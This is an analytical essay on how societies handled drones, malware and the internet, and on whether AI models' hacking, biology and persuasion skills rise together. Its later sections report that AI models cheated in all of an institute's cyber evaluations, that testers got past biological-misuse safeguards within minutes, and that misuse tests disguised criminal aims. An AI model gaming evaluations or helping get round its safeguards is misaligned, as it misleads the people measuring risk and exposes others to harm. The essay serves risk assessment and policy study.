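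In the war in Ukraine, both armies use enormous numbers of small drones, many of them assembled from hobby parts, and these cause a large share of the casualties. The low death toll from drones in peacetime is due more to how people have so far chosen to use them than to any limit on what they can do.

### How the defences work

The mildest defence is to require owners to register their drones. Britain has done so since November 2019 for drones between 250 grams and 20 kilograms. In the United States, owners had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). American rules also require most registered drones to broadcast an identity number, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point by radio, so that anyone nearby can receive them. Smugglers don't register, and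 they can switch the broadcast off or buy a drone without it. But if most lawful drones broadcast their identity, the police can concentrate on those that don't.

Manufacturers can build no-fly limits into a drone's software, which is known as geofencing. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and does not enter forbidden areas. The manufacturer is a strong chokepoint when one company dominates the market, as the Chinese firm DJI does. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition tried to cover the whole city with a no-fly zone for commercial drones. Islamic State reportedly got around it by altering the software or covering the satellite receiver with aluminium, though Rassler is unsure whether these methods worked.

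DJI had built these geofencing limits into its drones since 2013, but in January 2025 it removed them in the United States. It announced the change four days after a drone punched a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. American pilots now see a warning when they approach an airport or a prison, and they can dismiss it and fly on. DJI had already made a similar change in much of Europe. The company argued that responsibility belonged with the pilot and the regulator, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had never required geofencing. A determined attacker could always defeat geofencing, so its removal matters mainly for careless pilots, who are probably the majority of offenders. The change also shows that a government can't rely much on a safeguard that a company adopted voluntarily. The same is true of the refusals that AI developers train into their models,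 where no law requires them.

Radio receivers can detect a drone by picking up the signals between it and its controller, and can often locate the pilot as well. Radar detects the aircraft itself but can confuse it with a bird, so operators check with cameras and microphones. Police can jam the radio link, take it over and land the drone, or destroy the aircraft with a projectile, a net or a laser. Jamming drove the armies in Ukraine to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio link to detect or jam. The British strategy conceded that there was "no technological silver bullet" that would work against every drone.

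Prisons have another chokepoint, because a smuggler's drone has to deliver its load to somebody. Netting and reinforced windows prevent delivery whatever radio the drone uses, and British ministers put £40 million into prison security measures of this kind in 2025. Earlier security budgets were underspent, so lack of money wasn't always the obstacle. According to The Independent's *New report says prisons are too slow to respond to drone smuggling*, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that the prison service had spent only 75 per cent of a £100 million security budget for 2019 to 2022. It then spent £67 million of the £97 million allotted for the next three years.

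### Who may stop a drone

In the United States, the main obstacle to stopping drones was legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists the federal crimes a sheriff risked committing by stopping a drone. Reading its control signals could breach wiretap laws, and taking over those signals could count as computer hacking. Jamming them could break laws protecting communications, and shooting the drone down could count as destroying an aircraft. Congress had written most of these laws to protect telephone users, computer owners and airline passengers.

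In October 2018 Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from these laws when they protected certain sites. The defence and energy departments had similar powers. Everyone else could lawfully track a drone by camera or radar but not stop it. A stadium with a drone overhead, or a prison with one carrying a package over the wall, had to call a federal team, which might not be nearby.

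The SAFER SKIES Act extended the power to state and local police and to prison agencies. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. That was almost 11 years after a hobbyist's drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, and almost seven years after Gatwick closed its runway.

Even then, local officers could jam drones only if they met the conditions in a detailed rule that the two departments issued in July 2026. An officer must hold a drone pilot's certificate, complete a two-week course at a single FBI centre in Alabama and use equipment from an approved list, which so far has 21 systems from seven vendors. The officer must also judge that the threat is credible and that stopping the drone won't endanger people more than leaving it alone. The officer's agency must notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on the jammer or other countermeasure.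 Private guards and contractors may not operate the equipment, so a power company still has to wait for the police.

By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, and an FBI official expected it to train about 150 people a year. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so at that rate it would take 120 years to train one officer in each. The actual shortage is smaller, because the FBI expects most agencies to settle for detection, which requires only a 90-minute online course, and larger forces can lend their teams to smaller ones. The shortage still led 29 governors to ask for more training in October 2026, according to *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also complained about it that month, calling the single site an unnecessary bottleneck in *Comments on the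 Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026).

There are good reasons for the caution. A jammer that protects a prison can interfere with other people's communications, and a drone shot down over a stadium can fall on the crowd. Because the sectors share airspace and radio spectrum, one sector's defences can endanger another, so somebody has to coordinate them. Congress gave two federal departments counter-drone powers in 2018. Eight years later, in November 2026, those two and three other departments signed an agreement on how to test and deploy counter-drone equipment without endangering aircraft, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

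### Shared equipment, divided authority

British ministers wrote in 2019 that the problem posed by drones was "wider than any one government department", a description that could also apply to AI. Manufacturers improved batteries, motors and cameras for hobbyists and film crews, but those improvements also created work for prison officers, airport managers and soldiers, much as dynamite had for mine inspectors and magistrates.

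Drones were still an easier problem than AI is likely to be. The same receiver can detect a drone over a prison or a stadium, and the training to operate it applies at both. One list of approved equipment and one training centre can serve the whole country, even if the centre is too small. Those defending against AI-assisted fraud can share much less equipment or training with those defending against AI-assisted biological attacks.

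The Americans were slow mostly because they took years to decide who could use methods that already existed. This is discouraging for anyone who expects separate sectors to adapt quickly to AI, because here they all needed roughly the same permission and still waited years for it. The delay may be weaker evidence of how governments handle a deadlier threat, since drones had killed very few people outside war zones and legislators could put off acting. After the closures at Munich, the German cabinet took less than a week to approve a bill that would let the federal police shoot drones down.

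## Malware and the internet

Malware makes a computer carry out instructions that its owner never agreed to. It gets in through a flaw in the software, or through a person who gives away a password or opens the wrong file. The software's maker can correct a flaw by writing a patch and offering it to everyone who has a copy. Nobody could do that for rifles or dynamite after the sale. Even so, the software industry took about 15 years after the first large attack to make patching routine.

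### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The internet then linked about 60,000 machines, most of them used for research. The worm exploited two flaws in common system software and guessed weak passwords, and by the next morning it had clogged thousands of computers. It apparently did no permanent damage, but according to GAO (1989), which audits the government for Congress, experts thought a few changes would have let it erase files.

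The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is poorly supported. It reportedly came from estimating that the worm had reached a tenth of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and applying that share to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million.

University experts cleared most sites within two days, but they had no plan and nobody was in charge. Some sites disconnected from the internet, which kept the worm out but cut them off from news of the fix. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws. One manufacturer said that each fix required about 12 different patches for its various machines, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

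In mid-November DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had created the internet's forerunner, founded the first response centre, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, but it could not compel anyone to act. The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre three months later. GAO wanted a single body to oversee security across the whole internet, but governments and companies kept adding separate teams.

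### Windows as a chokepoint

Between 2000 and 2004 worms became a widespread problem. In May 2000 an email worm from the Philippines, with the subject line ILOVEYOU, spread worldwide in a day. Prosecutors had to drop the case against its suspected author because the country had no law against what he was accused of. Code Red and Nimda followed in 2001. In January 2003 Slammer reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. GAO's *Information Security* (2004) lists reported effects including cancelled flights, broken cash machines, a closed emergency call centre and the failure of two important systems at a nuclear power plant. In August 2003 Blaster and a variant called Welchia disrupted the network of the US Department of Veterans Affairs for two days. The department then installed automatic patching for its 300,000 PCs, according to Nextgov's *Plugging security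 holes* (2004).

Patches already existed for many of these flaws. Microsoft had issued the one for Slammer six months earlier, yet the worm reportedly infected some of Microsoft's own machines. CERT thought up-to-date patches would prevent about 95 per cent of network intrusions. But patches can crash other programs, so careful organisations test them first, and only 10 of the 24 federal agencies that GAO surveyed tested them all. A patch also reveals the flaw, because an attacker can compare the software before and after. Nextgov's *In need of a quick fix* (2003) described managers struggling to keep up as the time between warning and attack shrank. Blaster appeared less than four weeks after its patch. The Witty worm of March 2004 appeared one day after the flaw it used was announced.

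Estimates of malware's cost vary too widely to be very useful. GAO cites an industry estimate of $12.5 billion for the major virus attacks of 2003. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) quotes a London security firm that put the damage from malicious software at up to $107 billion before that year was over.

Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, writes in *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the Code Red and Nimda worms made some customers reconsider the company's web-server software. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all staff to put security first. Microsoft took 8,500 engineers off new work to review the Windows code, and spent more than $100 million on security in six months, according to *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002). The review did not catch everything, since the Slammer and Blaster worms both came after it.

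In October 2003 Microsoft began issuing patches on a fixed day each month. Until then it had released each one when it was ready, which made it hard for administrators to plan. Its customers' most common request had been about patch timing, according to Microsoft's *10 Years of Update Tuesdays* (2013), and other software and hardware companies later adopted similar schedules.

Microsoft also made flaws harder to exploit, including ones nobody had found yet. Many worms relied on a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has set aside room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, arranged by the attacker so that the computer runs it as instructions. One defence is to shuffle the positions of things in memory so that the attacker can't predict where they are. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* predicted that this defence would block most of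 the overflow tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks.

Such changes mattered because so many people used the same product. Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so one company's decision could protect homes, banks and hospitals at once. Geer and colleagues saw this dominance as the cause of the trouble. If nearly every computer has the same flaw, one worm can reach them all, just as one blight can destroy a country's crop if farmers plant a single variety. They wanted governments to break up this "monoculture" by using a mix of systems. The trade association that published their paper had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, though it said the paper's views were the authors' own.

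They were right about why the worms spread so fast, but security improved over the next few years mostly through the concentration they objected to. Windows still had more than 1.4 billion monthly active devices in 2023, and Microsoft could send patches to all of them. Worms still spread after these improvements. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, again using a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

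### Paying for bugs and finding them by machine

Software makers also began to pay outsiders for finding flaws. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered cash and merchandise in 1995. Few companies did the same until 2004, when Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical bugs, according to Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs and Money*. Microsoft started in 2011 and had paid more than $40 million by January 2022. Programmes listed on one platform, HackerOne, found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities between 2013 and 2019, according to Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*. Sridhar and Ng (2021) found evidence that bounties are a cost-effective defence for companies of all types. Ng worked at HackerOne, which earns its revenue from bounties, so it would be good to repeat the result on data that others can check.

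Software tools called fuzzers can look for bugs too. The simplest feed a program huge numbers of random or damaged files and watch for crashes, which often point to an exploitable flaw. Microsoft's SAGE, described in *SAGE* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar), is more systematic. It runs the program on an ordinary file and records each condition the program checks, such as whether a certain number is larger than 100. It then calculates how to alter the file so that one of those checks has a different result, runs the program on the new file, and repeats the process. This lets it test parts of the program that random files would rarely reach. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016) reports that SAGE found a third of all the bugs discovered by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7.

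Microsoft can pay for this kind of work, but volunteers maintain much of the free software that the internet runs on. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two years in encryption software used by a large share of secure websites. Google has offered free fuzzing to important open-source projects since 2016, and it reports that the service had helped fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities by February 2023 (Google, 2023).

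### A lead agency for every sector

A bank and a hospital can use the same patch, but each has to install it and needs to know what attackers are doing. The United States has organised this work by sector since 22 May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63. The directive made the Treasury the lead agency for banking, the Department of Energy for electricity, oil and gas, Health and Human Services for health, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. It also encouraged companies to set up information sharing and analysis centres, where competitors could warn each other about attacks. The banks opened the first in 1999.

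A 1998 directive gave the US government until 2003 to build a defence against deliberate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to OODA Loop. The Congressional Research Service (2001) listed among the open questions whether companies would be able and willing to share information, since admitting to a break-in could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. In 2015, Congress gave companies legal protection for sharing details of attacks, but it let the protection lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

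Later presidents revised the scheme but kept its basic structure. George W. Bush made the new Department of Homeland Security the coordinator in 2003, Barack Obama set the number of sectors at 16 in 2013, and Joe Biden updated the agencies' duties in April 2024. A lead agency doesn't necessarily have the power to give orders. When the Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check the cyber security of water systems, three states and two water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months. Many of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small to employ a security specialist who could act on a warning from a sharing centre.

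Three well-documented ransomware attacks show how sectors coped.

| Attack | How it got in | Losses | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry in the English health service, May 2017 | Computers without a patch that was two months old | About £92 million and an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments | One week |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | An old remote-access account with only a password | $4.4 million ransom, about half of it recovered, and fuel shortages in the south-eastern states | Five days to restart, then several more to restore supplies |
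| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | A remote-access portal with only a password | About $3.1 billion for its owner in 2024, and the records of about 193 million people | Weeks for the main services, about nine months for the last |

WannaCry spread as a worm, using an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The National Audit Office found that the health service had warned hospitals to install the patch, and that inspectors had visited 88 of the 236 hospital trusts before the attack and passed none. The Department of Health had a response plan but had never tested it locally, so at first it was unclear who should lead, as it had been in 1988.

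The Colonial pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The Transportation Security Administration is responsible for pipeline security. It had relied on voluntary guidelines, and in 2014 its pipeline security branch had the equivalent of one full-time employee. The agency issued its first compulsory cyber rules for pipelines three weeks after the attack on Colonial.

No single hospital could have fixed the weakness at Change Healthcare. The company passed claims and payments between insurers, pharmacies and doctors, and handled about one American patient record in three. When it went offline, 94 per cent of the hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey reported financial damage. A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, would probably have kept the intruders out of the portal they used. Ten months after the attack, the Department of Health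 and Human Services proposed making such checks compulsory.

Official audits suggest that the agencies often don't know how well protected their sectors are. In February 2022 GAO found that the agencies for only 3 of the 16 sectors had determined how widely companies were using the government's main cyber security guidelines. In January 2024, weeks before the Change Healthcare attack, it reported that none of the agencies responsible for manufacturing, energy, health and transport had determined how far companies had adopted the recommended protections against ransomware. This makes it hard to tell whether organising by sector has reduced attacks, but the pipeline case suggests that having a named agency lets a government act fast once it decides to.

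### Fraud, abuse imagery, drugs and propaganda

Computer worms spread over the internet, and cheap connections also helped fraudsters, drug dealers, propagandists and people who trade images of child abuse, often in the same years. The internet therefore meets the definition of a general-purpose harm enabler, but it is missing from the usual list of guns, explosives, drones and malware.

Different organisations dealt with each harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets abuse images taken down, began work in 1996. From 2009 platforms could use software that turns a known image into a short code and looks for matches, so staff don't have to examine the same picture again. The FBI closed Silk Road, an online drug market, in October 2013, more than two years after it opened, and a replacement appeared within weeks. In 2015 the European Union set up a small team to expose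 Russian disinformation. Fraud fell mainly to banks, payment regulators and the police.

Fraud has become the most common crime measured by the national crime survey in England and Wales. The Office for National Statistics estimates that fraud accounted for 4.5 million of the 9.7 million crimes in its headline measure in the year to June 2026, or 46 per cent. The share was about 30 per cent in the year to March 2017. It rose because fraud increased and almost every other type of crime fell. The headline measure excludes sexual offences and crimes against businesses, and the fraud figure includes fraud that did not involve the internet.

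The same survey suggests that defences against malware did little to stop fraud. Compared with the year to March 2017, "computer misuse", which covers hacking and viruses, was 54 per cent lower, despite a 23 per cent rise in the latest year, while fraud was 34 per cent higher. Better software may explain some of the fall, but criminals may also have found it easier to use somebody's card details than to break into a computer. According to the Office for National Statistics, the victim had no contact with the offender in 79 per cent of frauds in the year to March 2025. Teaching people to recognise a suspicious caller can't prevent most of those frauds, so banks have to detect the fraudulent payments.

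Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is broader. It applies to search engines and to services where users can post material or talk to each other, and one regulator, Ofcom, oversees them all. Each service must assess the risk that its users will meet illegal content. The assessment covers more than 130 priority offences, which Ofcom sorts into 17 kinds, including terrorism, child abuse, fraud, illegal drug and gun sales, and interference by foreign states. The service must then take proportionate steps against the risks it finds and remove illegal posts quickly once it knows about them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

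This works as a chokepoint because drug dealers and propagandists both need an audience, and most of that audience is on a few large platforms. Platforms can use the same moderators and reporting buttons against both. But the Act doesn't cover ordinary email or text messages, so it misses a lot of phishing. When its main duties took effect in March 2025, a separate duty on the largest platforms to keep out fraudulent advertisements had not yet begun. Some small forums said they would close rather than take on the legal risk. The American message board 4chan refused to pay a £20,000 fine and sued Ofcom in the United States.

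The government published its first consultation on the Act in October 2017, more than 20 years after people in Britain started using the web at home.

### How far the precedent goes

Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their case on this history in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that societies beat the worms with bounties, better software, automated testing and patches, without having to restrict who could use a computer. They add that when the US government tried restriction, by controlling exports of encryption software, it held back the technology that later made online banking safe. They are largely right, and the internet is a counterexample to the claim that AI is the first technology to help many kinds of wrongdoer at once.

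They also point out that fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and were free to download, yet helped defenders more than attackers, partly because a company can test its own software from the inside. This is less reassuring about AI because a fuzzer only reports a crash, and somebody with rare skills still has to turn it into a working attack. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can do some of that work too.

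Microsoft's change of approach may also be hard to repeat. The victims of its software's flaws were its own customers, who could complain and, in the case of web servers, switch to another product. A pensioner who loses money to an AI-written scam has probably never paid the company that trained the model, so that company has less commercial reason to prevent the harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful. Attackers had the advantage for a time, and in February 2000 a 15-year-old in Montreal knocked Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline. They think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. Microsoft's monthly patches came 15 years after the Morris worm, and compulsory cyber rules for pipelines came 23 years after the 1998 directive. Societies could tolerate learning this slowly because most attacks caused losses of money or time and killed few people.

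The internet's harms also emerged at different times. The worst run of worms was over by 2004, large online drug markets came after 2011, and foreign propaganda on social media became a major political issue in 2016. Ransomware shut down a major American fuel pipeline in 2021. Defenders could usually work on one threat while the next was still small. They will have less time with AI if its dangerous capabilities improve at the same time.

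## Do AI's dangerous skills rise together?

AI models have become better at hacking, biology and persuasion over the past few years. It is harder to show that improving one skill improves the others. For example, training a model to program better might also make it better at hacking and at explaining virology, even if the developer doesn't want that. Most of the evidence for such links comes from correlations between test scores, which are easy to misread.

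### Correlation and the general capability factor

Suppose that six models each take three tests marked out of 100. These scores are invented.

| Model | Released | Hacking | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2022 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 80 | 55 |
| E | 2026 | 75 | 75 | 45 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two tests. It is 1 if the order is the same on both, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The formula is

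ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. For hacking and biology, models A, B, C and E have the same rank on both tests, while D and F are each two places out. So Σd² is 8, and ρ is 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77.

Researchers also look for a single number that summarises all of a model's scores. They rescale the tests to have the same average and spread, then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If this sum accounts for most of the difference, they call it a general capability factor. In the invented table it accounts for about 95 per cent. Psychologists have applied the same idea to people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In people,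 the factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the difference, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

But among the three models from 2026, the one with the highest hacking score has the lowest biology score, and the rank correlation between the two tests is −1. The high correlation across the whole table comes entirely from the gap between old and new models. Many real studies also mix old and new models.

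### Gains in four domains

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, persuasion and autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without human help).

| Test | Earlier result | Result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
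| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above the experts' score |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% |

The biology questions were hard enough that the experts scored only 38 per cent. Models also overtook experts at diagnosing why a laboratory experiment had failed, and in late 2024 they began writing laboratory instructions that AISI judged workable. They still couldn't design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, because they made mistakes such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

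AISI measured persuasion by recording people's political attitudes before and after a conversation with a model. Larger models shifted attitudes more. Extra training aimed at persuasion had a bigger effect than size and made some small models about as persuasive as far larger ones.

All four domains improved, but not all at the same time. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024, but no model completed an expert-level cyber task, the kind that usually requires ten years of experience, until 2025. This fits a general rise over a few years better than it fits the strongest version of the claim, in which every group of defenders gets new work in the same month.

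### How fast cyber skills are growing

AISI's most detailed trend is for cyber attack. It measures each task by the time a human expert would need, then works out the longest tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the revised rate, the length multiplies by almost six in a year, rather than by about 2.8. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend.

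Other groups have found similar rates. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber attack since 2024. Three sets of tasks have now given doubling times between four and six months. METR's rate for software engineering is close to the two rates for hacking, which is some evidence that hacking improves along with ordinary programming, the skill most customers pay for.

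The exact numbers are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure how good those models are. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task so that it can compare old models with new ones, but it later found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which could inflate their scores.

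AISI has since built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into through a long series of steps. In the December 2025 report, models usually failed the second and third of nine stages in one range. A year later, two OpenAI models solved a much harder range in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had to find their own way in, because AISI had not deliberately planted one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the conditions favoured the models, since AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

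Nobody has published a comparable doubling time for biology or persuasion, so we can't tell whether those skills are growing as quickly. AISI's evidence on cyber attack is also about a year newer than its comparison of the four domains.

The same pattern appears in models from different companies. At the end of 2025, AISI put the best freely available models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. In July 2026, it found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Companies that catch up in general ability therefore seem to catch up in hacking at roughly the same time.

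### Dangerous knowledge and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared the general ability of 26 chat models with their dangerous knowledge. They calculated a general capability score for each model from 12 ordinary tests, including school mathematics, common sense and medical questions. This score captured about 71 per cent of the difference between the models. They then compared it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer.

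The general score's correlation with dangerous knowledge was 0.875 for biosecurity, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber security. (The paper prints these as negative percentages because it counts less knowledge as safer.) The ordinary tests correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average, so the general score predicted dangerous knowledge better than one ordinary test predicted another. This is partly because a score built from 12 tests is less noisy than any single test.

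These models are now very old, and they varied widely in size. The smallest had about half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while one of the strongest had 70 billion. Biosecurity knowledge correlated even more strongly with the amount of computing used in training (0.911) than with the general score. A model with 70 billion parameters should know more about viruses than a tiny one, just as it knows more about football or French history.

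Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared 17 newer tests. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. One would expect a much bigger drop between categories if each skill depended mainly on its own specialised training. None of Epoch's categories is specifically about dangerous skills, so applying these results to them requires assuming that hacking and virology behave like coding and mathematics, which the 2024 results make plausible.

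### How much is due to age and size?

Epoch warns about the problem shown in the invented table. One of its tests covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any measure. Some of Epoch's correlations also use as few as five models.

Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to remove the effect of the models' age. He took 19 models with scores on the same five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. For each test he drew a straight line through the scores over time and measured how far each model fell above or below it. If the tests had agreed only because newer models are better, the correlations between these distances would have been close to zero. They averaged 0.71, compared with 0.82 before the adjustment, and the general factor's share fell from 90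 to 77 per cent. A model that is good for its age on one test is therefore usually good for its age on the others. This is probably the best statistical evidence that skills rise together, though the sample is small and none of the tests measures dangerous skills.

Adjusting for age doesn't fully adjust for size, since companies release small and large models in the same month. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied a large sample of public leaderboard results and concluded that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a proxy for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model that separates size from skills. It fitted the data better than the usual factor analysis and had no such dominant factor.

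This weakens the idea that AI models have one underlying ability called intelligence, but it weakens the claim about harm much less. A company that trains a bigger model raises many skills at once, and defenders have the same extra work whether the cause is size or a single underlying ability.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is getting weaker. On four tests, it accounted for 92 per cent of the difference among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven released over the next six months, and 64 per cent among four released after that. He links this decline to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and outperform other models by more on some tests than on others.

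The last figure is weak evidence, because with only four models and four tests, even random scores would often produce a first factor of about that size. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When he pooled the models from all periods, the general factor still accounted for 93 per cent of the variance.

Krakauer also reports that most tests become negatively correlated once he subtracts the general factor, and he takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation. But the subtraction itself produces much of this effect. Removing what the tests have in common leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, and with five tests such remainders will have an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science questions, and simple arithmetic problems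 with coding. So there may be two partly separate groups of skills, but none of these tests measures how either group relates to hacking or weapons.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a sign of specialisation. On a wider collection of tests, the first factor captured about half the difference between models. A second factor, only borderline significant, separated models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that are good at images and hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the computer-task end, and several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, were at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models got better at those without becoming exceptional at mathematics.

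The essay describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and developers have to pay for each one, but they pay for all of them because customers want a model that can do everything. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. The essay treats the second factor and the large sums companies spend on specialised training data as slight evidence for the contingent world.

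Defenders would see dangerous skills rise in either world as long as funding continues. The difference matters most for interventions that change what a model can do. In a contingent world, a developer could leave the dangerous skill out. In a deep world, any model that is better at programming is also better at hacking, so the developer can limit the dangerous skill only by holding back the model or controlling who uses it.

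The answer probably differs between domains. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes nearly the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so hacking skill is likely to rise closely with programming skill. Dangerous biology depends more on specific knowledge that ordinary customers rarely need. The trends report mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning a dangerous skill while leaving its useful skills intact. In October 2026 AISI reported that this kind of filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, though it may not last, because someone with a copy of the model may be able to train the knowledge back in.

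Even if a developer filters biology out of a model's training data, progress in coding could restore some of the model's biological ability. AISI has tested whether coding agents, models that write and run software by themselves, can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from a published paper. If they can, withholding the original tools from the public won't provide much protection.

Specialised training can also raise one dangerous skill without raising the others, as it did in the small models trained for persuasion. A propagandist therefore doesn't need one of the most capable models, and a regulator who monitored only those would miss the smaller model the propagandist was using.

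More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. AISI found that general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attempts to get round their safeguards. Protection depends on how much effort a company puts in, and companies have put most of that effort into biology. Testers needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They usually found it much easier to get help with other kinds of harm. As general ability improves, safeguards may therefore do less to slow its use in fraud and network attacks than in biological attacks.

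### Test scores and harmful acts

A multiple-choice test about pathogens can't measure the ability to grow one. AISI's tests with laboratory instructions and cyber ranges are closer to real harm, but a simulated network without a security team is still easier to attack than a well-run company. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers also need to ask how attackers would use a model and how much damage would follow. A high-scoring model adds little risk if criminals can already do the same thing cheaply, while a model with a modest score can add a lot if it lets one person attack thousands of targets.

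The trends report has no figures for fraud, and the other evidence is far from enough to show whether fraud skills rise with AI's other dangerous skills. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), the most careful test, covered 14 models, most released in 2025, and three crimes: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. The researchers, who work at AISI, took each model through a crime in 12 requests, from planning to avoiding detection. They sometimes stated the criminal purpose and sometimes disguised it, for example as research for a security talk.

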